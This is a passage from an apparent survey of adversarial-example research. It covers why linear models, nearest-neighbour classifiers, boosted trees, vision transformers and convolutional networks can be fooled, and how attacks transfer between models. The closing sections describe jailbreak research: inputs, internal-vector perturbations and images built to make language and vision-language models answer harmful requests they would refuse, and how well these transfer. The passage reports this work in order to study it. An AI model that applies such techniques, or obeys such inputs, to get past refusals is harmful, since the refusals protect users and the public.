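*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) used an attack that respects these rules to compare neural networks with kernel machines, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples. The kernel machines were more robust on datasets of phishing websites and bank marketing records. The neural network was clearly more robust on Adult, a dataset of census records, and the paper leaves the reason to future work.

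Audio recordings, unlike photographs, contain silences, where even faint noise stands out. *NCCR* (2025), a study of speaker recognition, describes a method that uses this to detect adversarial recordings. The method helps a defender notice the perturbation but doesn't explain why the network responds to it.

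## Vulnerability from linear models to vision transformers

Linear classifiers can be vulnerable even though they have no hidden layers, which is evidence against superposition as the only cause. Some other kinds of model have no usable gradients. If small perturbations fool those models too, then adversarial vulnerability doesn't require usable gradients.

### A linear classifier in numbers

Suppose a linear classifier for MNIST digits has 784 inputs, each with a weight of 0.05 or −0.05, and an attacker can change each input by 0.1. If every change has the same sign as its weight, each adds 0.005 to the score, for a total of 784 × 0.005 = 3.92. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift is √784 × 0.005 = 0.14. The aligned change shifts the score 28 times as much, although both changes have the same size in every ℓp norm.

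Random noise is therefore a poor substitute for an attack, even during training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel. It still misclassified 86.2 percent of one-step adversarial examples, compared with 89.4 percent after ordinary training. Linear classifiers are as fragile in practice as the arithmetic suggests. A one-step attack with a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate of one that distinguished 3s from 7s from 1.6 percent to 99 percent.

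Tanay and Griffin object that high dimension alone can't explain this, because the classifier's score is a sum over the same inputs and so also grows with their number. They enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels a side, which gave the classifier about 50 times as many inputs. The L2 change needed to fool it on 99 percent of test digits rose from 4.6 to 31, but the typical change per pixel stayed nearly the same, at 0.16 before and 0.155 after.

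They also constructed a task with 10,000 inputs on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. An attacker must turn the right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and then a person couldn't name the class either.

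### Tilting the boundary

Tanay and Griffin argue that a linear classifier's vulnerability depends on the direction of its weight vector. They measure the angle between this vector and the line joining the average images of the two classes. When the angle is zero, the most efficient attack moves an image toward the average of the other class, so people can see what has changed. When the angle is close to 90 degrees, the most efficient attack moves the image almost perpendicular to that line.

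They then replaced 5 percent of the half-noise images with pure noise and kept the labels, so no classifier could do better than guess on those images. A regularised classifier tilted by only 3 percent of a right angle. Without regularisation, the classifier, which had no hidden layer, memorised every training label. This tilted it by 97 percent of a right angle and made it change its answer after barely visible, noise-like perturbations.

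On the 3s and 7s, weaker regularisation increased the tilt from 5 to 92 percent of a right angle. Some tilt improved accuracy on test digits, but beyond a certain point the classifier only overfitted.

Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, tilted boundaries on purpose. Let $w$ be the weight vector and $u$ a direction in which real images don't vary, so that $u \cdot x = 0$ for every image $x$. Adding a multiple of $u$ to the weights doesn't change any image's score:

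$$(w + ku) \cdot x = w \cdot x.$$

But the distance from the image to the boundary is the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector, so it shrinks as $k$ grows. If $w$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to $u$, setting $k = 100$ brings the boundary 100 times closer. When Tanay and colleagues did this to a classifier of 3s and 7s, its error rate stayed at 2.0 percent.

A similar change to the first layer of a four-layer network trained on SVHN reduced the median L2 size of a successful perturbation from 1.5 to 0.067 but left accuracy unchanged at 92.0 percent. Test accuracy therefore can't reveal a tilt, but the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training tilts deep networks in this way. Tanay and colleagues offer indirect evidence that it does. They made modern networks respond to a chosen imperceptible signal by tampering with as little as 0.1 percent of the CIFAR-10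 training images. This suggests that these networks easily learn from directions in which the data hardly vary.

### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training images and gives each new image the label of the closest one. The label changes only at the boundaries between classes, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. An obvious attack, moving the image in a straight line toward a training image of another class, often doesn't find the smallest change that alters the label.

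Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, found a way to compute the shortest one. For an image $z$ and a training image $x_j$ of another class, they look for the smallest $\delta$ that makes $z + \delta$ at least as close to $x_j$ as to every training image $x_i$ of the correct class:

$$\|z+\delta-x_j\|^2 \le \|z+\delta-x_i\|^2 \quad \text{for all such } i.$$

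The squared terms in $\delta$ cancel, leaving linear conditions that a standard optimisation method can solve exactly. Repeating this for every candidate $x_j$ and keeping the smallest $\delta$ gives the best attack. An MNIST image has about 54,000 candidates, but quick checks rule out all but two or three on average. On MNIST, the exact attack needed an average L2 change of 1.49 and the simplest straight-line attack needed 1.85, so the weaker attack overstates robustness by about a quarter.

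At an L-infinity budget of 0.1, the nearest-neighbour classifier got 27.1 percent of MNIST digits wrong, compared with 81.7 percent for a small convolutional network. On Fashion-MNIST, the advantage almost disappeared, with error rates of 78.3 percent for the nearest-neighbour classifier and 81.9 percent for the network.

Memorization fits these failures well. A memorizing classifier gives each input the label of the nearest training image, even if that label is wrong. Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020) show in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* that no classifier is more robust than this one on the training data if the attacker must stay within the region of inputs nearest to the original training image. That is nearly true by definition, but it means that the vulnerability concerns new images, which may lie close to the edge of a region.

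Too little data also contributes to vulnerability. Unlike the robust classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof, Wang and colleagues' classifier used only the training digits, and it compared digits by Euclidean distance instead of L-infinity.

### Decision trees

A decision tree asks a series of questions about single inputs, such as whether a given pixel is brighter than 0.4, and the answers lead to a prediction. Boosted trees add up the predictions of many trees. Their output also moves in jumps, so Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, attacked them without gradients:

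1. Choose a direction in which to change the image.
2. Find the distance to the nearest error in that direction by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.
3. Try slightly different directions and move toward those in which the distance is shorter.

This works because the distance to the boundary usually varies smoothly with the direction, even though the model's output doesn't. Against 200 boosted trees trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, the attack found perturbations that look like imperceptible noise.

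Chen and colleagues explain the failure with an example of ten points that a tree can split in two ways. One split classifies 80 percent of the points correctly, but all ten lie so close to it that an attacker can make every answer wrong. The other classifies 70 percent correctly, even under attack. Ordinary training picks the more accurate split, which relies on what Ilyas and colleagues call a useful, non-robust feature. Chen and colleagues instead score each split by how well it separates the data after a worst-case perturbation. The resulting trees were so much harder to fool that one successful perturbation of a digit contained a faint 8.

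*Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) gives a fast, exact attack on ensembles of decision stumps, which are trees with a single split. An L-infinity budget lets the attacker change each pixel independently, so the attack finds the most damaging value for each pixel separately and adds up the effects. The attack on a linear classifier works the same way, except that the effect of changing a pixel grows linearly instead of in jumps.

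### Radial-basis networks

A linear classifier becomes more confident as an input moves further from the decision boundary. A radial-basis network becomes less confident as an input moves away from certain stored centres. It is differentiable, so Goodfellow and colleagues could attack it with the usual gradient-based method. The table compares it with the other models on MNIST. The two perturbation budgets come from different studies, so only rows with the same budget are directly comparable.

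| Model | L-infinity budget | Error rate under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ten classes | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Deep network (maxout) | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Radial-basis network | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional network | 0.1 | 81.7% | – |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.1 | 27.1% | – |

The radial-basis network is wrong more than half the time, but with almost no confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues take this as support for their view that excessive linearity causes adversarial examples. They also tested several models on pure random noise. The maxout network gave some digit a probability above 50 percent for 98.35 percent of the images, and the radial-basis network did so for none.

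However, Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack treats the loss as linear, so it probably works least well on the least linear model. A stronger attack might raise the 55.4 percent. Radial-basis networks also generalise poorly, and when Goodfellow and colleagues tried to train deep versions that resisted attacks, the networks had high error rates even on the training data.

### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

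A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, so its early layers respond to local patterns such as edges. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses attention, which lets every patch draw on information from all the others. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) compared publicly available ImageNet models of both kinds, none of them adversarially trained. The table gives some of the results under AutoAttack.

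| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.001 | At 0.003 | At 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (ViT-B/16) | 75.7% | 39.8% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| The same architecture trained with SAM | 76.7% | 59.8% | 26.0% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B/16 with convolutional early layers | 84.0% | 27.7% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Transformer with local attention (Swin-S) | 81.8% | 7.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Convolutional (ResNet50-32x4d) | 77.6% | 13.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
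| Convolutional (VGG16) | 71.6% | 16.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Shao and colleagues conclude that transformers are more robust, citing 59.8 percent for a transformer trained with sharpness-aware minimization and 16.7 percent for the best purely convolutional network. But none of the convolutional networks had this training, and Swin-S, also a transformer, does worse than both convolutional networks in the table.

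The budgets are also tiny. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. At 0.01, or about 2.5 steps, every model fails on nearly all images.

Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to high frequencies, meaning fine detail such as sharp edges and pixel-level noise. They computed PGD perturbations, removed either the high or the low frequencies, and added the rest to the image. At a budget of 0.01, the high-frequency part alone reduced accuracy to 3.3 percent for the ResNet and 33.4 percent for ViT-B/16. The low-frequency part alone left it at 59.0 percent for the ResNet and 55.8 percent for ViT-B/16.

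The high-frequency filter kept about 73 percent of the frequency components and the low-frequency filter only 2 percent, so the two parts are hard to compare within one network. The comparison between networks is still informative, and it fits the explanation based on non-robust features. Adding convolutional early layers to ViT-B/16 raised its clean accuracy by 8 points but reduced its accuracy under the high-frequency perturbations from 33.4 to 7.3 percent.

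Pixel attacks may favour transformers over convolutional networks, because they mostly add high-frequency noise and convolutional networks rely more on high-frequency information. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, therefore attacked images through their Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Changing pixels was the most effective attack on the two ResNets they tested, while changing phases was the most effective on the ViT and Swin transformers. When the perturbations were large enough to succeed often, these transformers were more vulnerable to the phase attack than the ResNets were.

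### Why the comparisons disagree

Some studies find transformers more robust than convolutional networks, and others find the two about equal. In 2021, Yutong Bai and colleagues trained both in the same set-up and, according to Kim and colleagues, found similar robustness. Shao and colleagues avoided a shared set-up because one set of training choices can favor one architecture over another. They used models whose designers had tuned them separately, but this mixes the effects of architecture and training.

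Training can affect robustness by as much as the gap in question. Shao and colleagues found that a ViT-B/16 trained with sharpness-aware minimization was 20 points more robust than the standard one at a budget of 0.001. The two models also differed in pretraining, so sharpness-aware minimization may not account for all 20 points. Kim and colleagues found that DeiT-S, a transformer trained partly to imitate a convolutional network, was most vulnerable to pixel attacks, as the ResNets were. A version trained without a convolutional teacher was more vulnerable to phase attacks, as the other transformers were.

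The gap in robustness between vision transformers and CNNs also depends on the size of the perturbation. Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, attacked public models with PGD. With perturbations of 0.3/255, a ViT-B/16 trained only on the standard ImageNet data misclassified 68.3 percent of images and a ResNet-50 misclassified 86.3 percent. At 1/255, the gap nearly disappeared, with error rates of 96.8 and 99.5 percent. Using the same dataset therefore didn't remove the gap at the smaller size, although the rest of the training still differed.

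At the smallest budget, 0.1/255, the order seems to reverse for some models because the error rates include images that the models misclassified before the attack. The attack raised the error rate of a larger transformer, ViT-L/16, from 20.8 to 44.9 percent, and that of the ResNet-50 from 7.0 to 35.8 percent. It therefore added fewer errors for the transformer (24.1 points) than for the ResNet (28.8 points).

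Benz and colleagues acknowledge that using public models makes it nearly impossible to rule out causes other than architecture. The evidence suggests that different perturbations work best on each model family, but it doesn't show that transformers are more robust in general.

### Visible marks that fool both families

In *STROKE* (October 2026), Gupta, Pandya and colleagues attacked both families by drawing short coloured lines on images. The attacker sees only the model's output probabilities. The attack tries 25 random lines at a time and keeps the one that most reduces the probability of the original answer. Once the lines cover about 2 percent of the image, it starts replacing existing lines with better ones. Each line is 24 by 2 pixels, so it takes about 21 lines without overlaps to cover 2 percent of a standard ImageNet picture.

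| Model | Family | Images fooled | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 98.4% | 796 |
| VGG-16 | Convolutional | 100.0% | 176 |
| DenseNet-121 | Convolutional | 100.0% | 180 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 99.6% | 653 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 95.2% | 1,131 |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 98.4% | 780 |
| DeiT-B | Transformer | 99.8% | 592 |

The 2 percent limit applies to the average over a batch of images, so the lines can cover more than 2 percent of some images. The lines are also clearly visible, unlike the perturbations in the other comparisons. The attack fooled two adversarially trained ResNet-50s on every image, and it needed fewer queries than it did for the ordinary ResNet-50. Training these models against faint changes to every pixel evidently did not protect them from conspicuous changes to a few pixels.

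Gupta and colleagues suggest that the attack exposes a vulnerability common to both families. Both do fail under the same kind of change, but the attack tailors the lines to each model and image, so the causes could still differ. The lines also transferred less well between the two families than among related convolutional networks.

### What depends on the kind of model

A model can have adversarial examples without gradients or hidden layers. Most of these models base their answers on a sum over many inputs. A linear classifier does so directly, nearest neighbours does so because the boundary between any two training images is flat, and boosted trees add up many small votes. An attacker can make many small changes that all push such a sum in the same direction. As the half-noise images show, this produces adversarial examples only if the sum depends on something other than what people use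 to tell the classes apart.

The dataset also affects robustness across models. Andriushchenko and Hein trained boosted trees to be robust and proved that their error rate was at most 12.5 percent on MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the bound was 74.7 percent with a budget of only 8/255. Adversarially trained networks show the same gap. Rounding may be part of the reason in both cases, since a tree that splits on whether a pixel is brighter than 0.5 treats the pixel as either black or white.

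The form of the most effective perturbation depends on the architecture. Benz and colleagues trained three small networks on just two images, one with a vertical black stripe in the centre and one with a horizontal stripe. The perturbation that fooled the convolutional network consisted of faint stripes all over the image, because the network's filters respond to a stripe wherever it appears. For the fully connected network, which has a separate weight for each position, the perturbation was mainly a single stripe in the centre. For the transformer, it consisted of square patches.

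## What transfer between models says about causes

An adversarial example built against one model often fools others that the attacker never saw, and the proposed causes imply different patterns of transfer. If an attack works by adding patterns that are predictive in the data, it should transfer to any model that has learned those patterns, and should usually push it to the same wrong class. If it exploits a quirk of one trained model, it should fool only that model, as Nakkiran's specially built examples did. If the cause is excessive linearity, or decision boundaries that lie in similar places for some other reason, attacks should transfer among models that compute similar functions and fail as the functions diverge.

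Two of the other explanations give less reason to expect transfer. Gilmer and colleagues' theorem shows that most inputs have an error close by but doesn't specify its direction, so two models need not share any adversarial examples. If memorized label noise is the cause, attacks should transfer between networks that memorized the same wrong labels, but not between networks trained on separate data.

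### Five kinds of classifier

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, split MNIST's training digits into five non-overlapping sets of 10,000. On each set they trained a neural network, a logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities), a linear support vector machine (which places its boundary as far as possible from the training examples), a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier. They then created adversarial examples against each model and tested them on the other four models of the same kind. More than 94 percent of the examples transferred between logistic regressions, and at least 49 percent transferred between neural networks. Rates were lower for the other three kinds.

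Memorized wrong labels can't explain this, because no two models had seen the same images. Linearity explains the first figure well. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) shows that two logistic regressions trained on different subsets of MNIST's 3s and 7s have nearly the same weights, so an attack on one is close to an attack on the other.

Papernot and colleagues also tested transfer from one kind of model to another. The support vector machine misclassified 91.43 percent of the examples built against the logistic regression, and the decision tree misclassified 87.42 percent. The neural network was the hardest to fool, misclassifying at most 38.27 percent of the examples from any source model. The linear explanation predicts the support vector machine's high error rate, since it and the logistic regression are both linear. The decision tree's high error rate may not be good evidence for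 shared patterns, even though the tree isn't linear. The attacks changed pixels by about a quarter of their range, and a tree that checks a few pixels may fail under changes of that size whether or not they contain a pattern.

Papernot and colleagues attacked image classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google without knowing how they worked. They sent each service 800 queries and trained a logistic regression to copy its answers. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19 percent of the adversarial examples built against its copy, and Google's misclassified 88.94 percent. This supports the prediction that adversarial examples transfer between models that learn similar functions, since the attackers trained each copy to be similar to its target.

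### How close the boundaries are

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, directly measured how close two networks' decision boundaries are. Starting from an MNIST digit, they moved in the direction of an attack on one network and recorded where they crossed each network's boundary. The attacked network's boundary was on average 1.64 away in L2 distance, and the second network's boundary was typically only 0.32 from it. This gap grew to 0.63 when the second network had been adversarially trained. The attacks had a length of 5, so they went past both boundaries.

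A large budget also gives the attacker more directions to choose from. Suppose moving straight along the gradient reaches the boundary after a fraction $\alpha$ of the budget. If the loss is roughly linear, any direction whose overlap with the gradient is at least $\alpha$ also reaches it within the budget. The squared overlaps of perpendicular directions with the gradient can't add up to more than 1, so the number of perpendicular directions that work is at most

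$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor.$$

An attacker with three times the budget needed to fool a network has nine orthogonal directions that fool it, and one with five times the budget has 25. Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 such directions for one fully connected network, of which 25 also fooled a second. For two convolutional networks, they found 15 and 2. A transfer rate thus depends partly on how far the attacker's budget exceeds the minimum needed.

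Another attack, built without using any model, moves each image of a 3 toward the average 7, and each 7 toward the average 3, by an L2 distance of 4. The correct digit is still obvious to a person, though some images show a faint trace of the other digit.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
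| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The same method worked on software. Changing fewer than 10 of the 1,000 yes-or-no features that described each app reduced accuracy from above 94 percent to 65 percent for a linear malware detector and 72 percent for a neural network.

A quirk of one model can't explain the transfer, because the attack is the same for every model. But the result doesn't show whether the attack transfers because the models learned the same patterns or because they all behave roughly linearly. The difference between two class averages is a pattern in the data, and it is also the kind of pattern that a linear model learns most easily.

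### Learning from another model's adversarial examples

If the feature-based explanation is right and attacks transfer because two models use the same non-robust features, then architectures that learn those features more readily should also be easier to fool with them. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with the fixed-rule relabelled images they had made by attacking a ResNet-50. They trained five architectures on these images and measured each one's accuracy on the ordinary test set. They also trained the same architectures on ordinary data and measured how often attacks on the ResNet-50 fooled the resulting models. The architectures that learned more from the relabelled images were also fooled more often.

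Linearity alone gives no reason to expect this link, so the link is good evidence for shared patterns. But it rests on only five architectures, and some of them may resemble a ResNet-50 in many ways. A similar architecture would probably learn the same patterns easily and also have similar decision boundaries.

Changing the training objective separates these possibilities a little. Li and colleagues built attacks against networks trained with labels and against networks trained by contrastive learning, masked image modelling and diffusion, each with a linear classifier on top. Attacks transferred well between three architectures trained with labels but poorly between training methods, even from a ResNet-50 trained with labels to one trained by contrastive learning. In this experiment, how a network was trained mattered more than its architecture. Shared patterns could still explain transfer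 if non-robust features are specific to one way of learning, as Li and colleagues concluded from their other experiments.

Results from adversarially trained networks are hard to explain by non-robust features alone. If those features were the only reason attacks transfer, training a network to ignore them should make it a poor source of transferable attacks. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found instead that examples built against robust classifiers fooled ordinary classifiers more often than examples built against other ordinary classifiers did. The advantage declined when the perturbations used to train the robust classifier became too large. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) reports the same for attacks aimed at a chosen class, which are harder to transfer. Slightly robust convolutional networks produced attacks that worked on all the ordinary networks tested,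 including transformers.

*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* explains this by proposing that a slightly robust network's features overlap with those of every ordinary network, even though two ordinary networks may have little in common. On this reading, the patterns most responsible for transfer are fragile enough for an attacker to change but robust enough for most networks to learn.

### Transformers and convolutional networks

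Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, measured transfer among vision transformers, conventional ResNets and Big Transfer models, which are convolutional networks pretrained, like the transformers, on a very large image collection. For each pair of models, they took 1,000 images that both classified correctly, ran three attacks with an L-infinity budget of 0.031, and reported the most successful one. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results. Where the source and target are the same, the target is an independently trained copy.

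| Attack built against | Fools transformer (ViT-L-16) | Fools Big Transfer (BiT-50x1) | Fools ResNet-56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (ViT-L-16) | 89.6% | 42.5% | 13.0% |
| Big Transfer (BiT-50x1) | 5.7% | 100.0% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-56 | 5.3% | 22.5% | 85.9% |

High transfer within a family and low transfer between families fit the prediction about similar functions. They also fit the explanation that transfer comes from shared patterns, if each family learns different patterns, as the earlier results on high-frequency detail suggest. But they count against the idea that all accurate networks learn the same non-robust features from a dataset.

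The families differ in pretraining as well as architecture. Big Transfer (BiT) models and ResNets are both convolutional, yet attacks on BiT-50x1 fooled the ResNet in only 7.0 percent of cases. Attacks on the transformer, whose pretraining was more like BiT-50x1's, fooled BiT-50x1 in 42.5 percent of cases.

In the table, attacks on the transformer also fooled BiT-50x1 more than seven times as often as attacks on BiT-50x1 fooled the transformer. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found similar asymmetries among 18 ImageNet models. For example, attacks on VGG-16 transferred well to Inception-v2, but attacks on Inception-v2 transferred poorly to VGG-16. A transfer rate therefore can't just measure how much two models have in common, because that would be the same in both directions. Shared patterns can still produce an asymmetry. If one model relies on pattern A and another on A and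 B, an attack on the first will reverse A and may fool both, while an attack on the second may reverse only B, which the first model doesn't use.

Low transfer doesn't stop an attacker from fooling both families with one image. Mahmood and colleagues combined the gradients of a transformer and a Big Transfer model to attack a defence that picks one of the two at random for each input. The attack succeeded 74.0 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 91.8 percent on ImageNet, where the maximum perturbation was twice as large. The ImageNet figure implies that at least 83.6 percent of the images fooled both models. This doesn't prove that the two share a weakness, because the attack may have fitted a separate perturbation for each model within the size limit.

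### How much depends on the attack

Changing the attack can alter a transfer rate as much as changing the target model. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) tested 12 attack methods on 18 ImageNet models with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table shows how often adversarial examples made against a ResNet-50 with three of these methods fooled other networks.

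| Method | ResNet-50 itself | VGG16 | DenseNet-121 | Transformer (ViT-B/16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100.0% | 40.9% | 49.0% | 2.3% |
| PGD with random resizing and padding | 100.0% | 76.3% | 85.4% | 7.1% |
| Linear back-propagation | 100.0% | 91.5% | 92.9% | 9.5% |

All three methods fooled the ResNet-50 on every image, but transfer from it to VGG16 more than doubled between the weakest method and the strongest. A researcher who used only PGD might have concluded that most of these examples exploited quirks of the ResNet-50. Linear back-propagation, which transferred best to VGG16, ignores some of the network's nonlinear parts when it computes the gradient. Its success is modest evidence for the linear explanation, because it suggests that the part of the function that networks share is closer to linear than the rest.

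Transfer between model families remained low with every method. The highest rate Yu and colleagues recorded for attacks from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 was 13.4 percent.

In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi (2025) attacked single neurons instead of the final answer. They had found that earlier attacks on a middle layer of VGG16 left about 83 percent of its 512 neurons largely unaffected and put similar circular textures on every image. They trained a separate image generator to disrupt each neuron and kept the 40 whose attacks transferred best to another network. With one attempt per image, the best generator changed the answers of 16 convolutional networks 84.0 percent of the time on average, compared with 71.5 percent for the best earlier method. For seven transformers, the average was 25.0 percent. The generators' success supports the idea that networks share recognisable visual patterns. But Nakka and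 Alahi chose neurons by how well their attacks transferred, so we can't tell from their results how often ordinary attacks exploit such patterns.

Attacks that fool their source model more often don't necessarily transfer better to other models. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) suggests that the relation may even be inverse. An iterative attack fooled the source model more than 99 percent of the time, but the one-step attack, which fooled it least often, transferred more. An attack that takes many steps can fit details of the source model that no other model has.

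### The same mistake or a different one

Most transfer rates count any error by the second model, so they don't show whether both models choose the same wrong class, which is the feature-based explanation's second prediction. *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2021) therefore separates three outcomes: the second model is not fooled, makes the same mistake as the first, or makes a different one.

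On Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another ten-class set of photographs, most transferred examples caused both models to make the same mistake. If the second model had picked at random among the nine wrong classes, its mistake would have matched the first model's about 11 percent of the time. The more often attacks transferred between two models, the more often they caused the same mistake in both, with a correlation above 0.99.

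Some of the agreement between models may arise because certain classes are close for almost every model. For example, an attacker who accepts any error will usually push a cat toward "dog". Attacks aimed at a random class avoid this problem, and they still caused models to make the same mistake more often than chance. In a test with 100 types of aircraft, when such attacks transferred from a ResNet-18 to a VGG-16, both models made the same mistake in 6.0 to 9.8 percent of cases, compared with about 1 percent by chance.

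Networks always made some different mistakes, though, even when they had the same architecture and starting weights. On STL-10, about 20 percent of one-step attacks aimed at a chosen class caused different mistakes in two such networks. Larger perturbations caused more shared mistakes but did not reduce the number of different ones.

Waseda and colleagues propose that an image can contain faint patterns of two classes, and that models weigh these patterns differently. To test this, they perturbed CIFAR-10 images so that a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 gave two different wrong answers, each chosen at random. They then trained new networks on these images, labelled with either the original ResNet-18's wrong answer or the original VGG-16's. Two new networks trained on the ResNet-18's answers scored 51.3 and 53.9 percent on ordinary test images. When trained on the VGG-16's answers, a new VGG-16 scored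 71.0 percent, but a new ResNet-18 scored only 10.2 percent, which is chance level.

So one perturbation can contain useful patterns from two classes, although the last figure shows that not every network can learn them. The random labels also do not rule out the leak that Goh measured. The attack was designed to produce two different errors, so it shows that patterns can cause different mistakes, not that they usually do. Quirks of the second model could also determine its answer once a perturbation has weakened the evidence for the right class.

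Attacking several models at once should favour the patterns those models share. Waseda and colleagues compared attacks on a ResNet-18 alone with attacks on a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121 together, using 5,000 images and a random target class for each image.

| | ResNet-18 alone | ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled the ResNet-18 | 4,586 | 3,012 |
| Also caused the same mistake in a VGG-16 | 426 | 842 |
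| Also caused a different mistake in a VGG-16 | 250 | 216 |

The joint attack fooled the ResNet-18 less often but caused the same mistake in the VGG-16 about twice as often. This would make sense if the attack replaced patterns or quirks specific to the ResNet-18 with shared ones. Attacking enough models together may even push the perturbations toward patterns that people use. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that adversarial examples can also transfer to people who have little time to look. It interprets the human-recognisable features in some perturbations as a sign that those perturbations contain real information about the target class.

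### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argue that transfer depends on where the attacker makes the change. An attack on the input can transfer, but an attack on a network's representation, the numbers it computes internally from the input, can transfer only if the two networks' representations are aligned.

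They prove this for a simple case. One network turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$ of $H$ numbers, and its output is the weighted sum $w \cdot \phi(x)$. A second network has the same representation rotated by a matrix $Q$, and weights that undo the rotation:

$$\tilde f(x) = (Q^T w)\cdot\left(Q^{-1}\phi(x)\right) = w\cdot\phi(x).$$

The two networks give the same output for every input, so any attack on the input harms both equally. Now suppose the attacker adds a vector $\delta$ to the representation instead. The first network's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot Q\delta$. With a limited L2 budget, the best attack on the first network points along $w$. The transfer ratio, which is the harm to the second network divided by the harm to the first, is then

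$$R = \frac{w \cdot Qw}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and its rotated copy.

If the rotation is random, the rotated copy points in a random direction, and $R$ is one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. It is equally likely to be positive or negative, so half of all attacks push the second network the wrong way. The squares of the vector's $H$ coordinates add up to 1, so each averages $1/H$, which is the variance of $R$. With 4,096 dimensions, the typical size of $R$ is 1/64, so an attack has about 1.6 percent as much effect on the second network as on the first. The chance that $R$ exceeds 0.1 in size is below three in a billion. As $H$ grows, the chance of strong transfer falls exponentially, but the average size of the harm falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{H}$, not exponentially as Gupta and colleagues describe it.

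The first half of the proof is true almost by definition, since identical functions must fail on identical inputs. But it shows that two networks can share every adversarial example even if no unit in one resembles any unit in the other. Transfer is therefore evidence about the functions that networks compute, and only indirectly about their internal features. The result is also consistent with superposition, because a rotation leaves the angles between features unchanged, so both networks have the same interference.

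### Tests on classifiers and language models

Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18s on CIFAR-10, varying only the random seed. They looked for a single perturbation that made a network classify 20 images of one class as another, and applied it either to the pixels or to the activations of a chosen layer. Pixel attacks worked about as well on new networks as on those they were built against. Activation attacks worked on the networks they were built against but rarely on new ones, with some exceptions at the first layer, where the representations may not have diverged much.

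The pixel attacks are a weak test of ordinary adversarial examples because their budgets ran from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest budget is eight times the usual one for CIFAR-10 and could leave visible traces of the target class. Attacking up to seven networks together also didn't improve transfer, although Waseda and colleagues found that it did with small perturbations.

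For language models, the counterpart of an adversarial image is an input that makes a model answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Text attacks can transfer between models. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks built on an open model raised a harmfulness score by around 24 percent on four proprietary models. They then attacked eight open models using continuous vectors instead of words. These attacks often succeeded on the model they were built for, though the results varied a lot between runs. They almost always failed on independently developed models with representations of the same size.

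Attacks on internal vectors did transfer between models with a common origin. Gupta and colleagues made 13 versions of one Llama 3 model by further training it on three datasets, and the attacks transferred consistently between versions. For any two versions, the average cosine similarity of their representations was above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models. Yet some pairs of independent models scored as high as 0.99 on a second measure, which ignores rotations. Those pairs are close to the case in the proof, where the representations match except for their orientation and attacks on them fail to transfer.

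### Images that fail to fool a second vision-language model

Many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, consist of an image network, a language model, and an adapter that converts the image network's output into vectors the language model can use. Gupta and colleagues report that two research groups, led by Rylan Schaeffer and Javier Rando, independently found in 2024 that images built to make one vision-language model comply with harmful requests did not work on others. Even building the images against eight models at once hardly helped.

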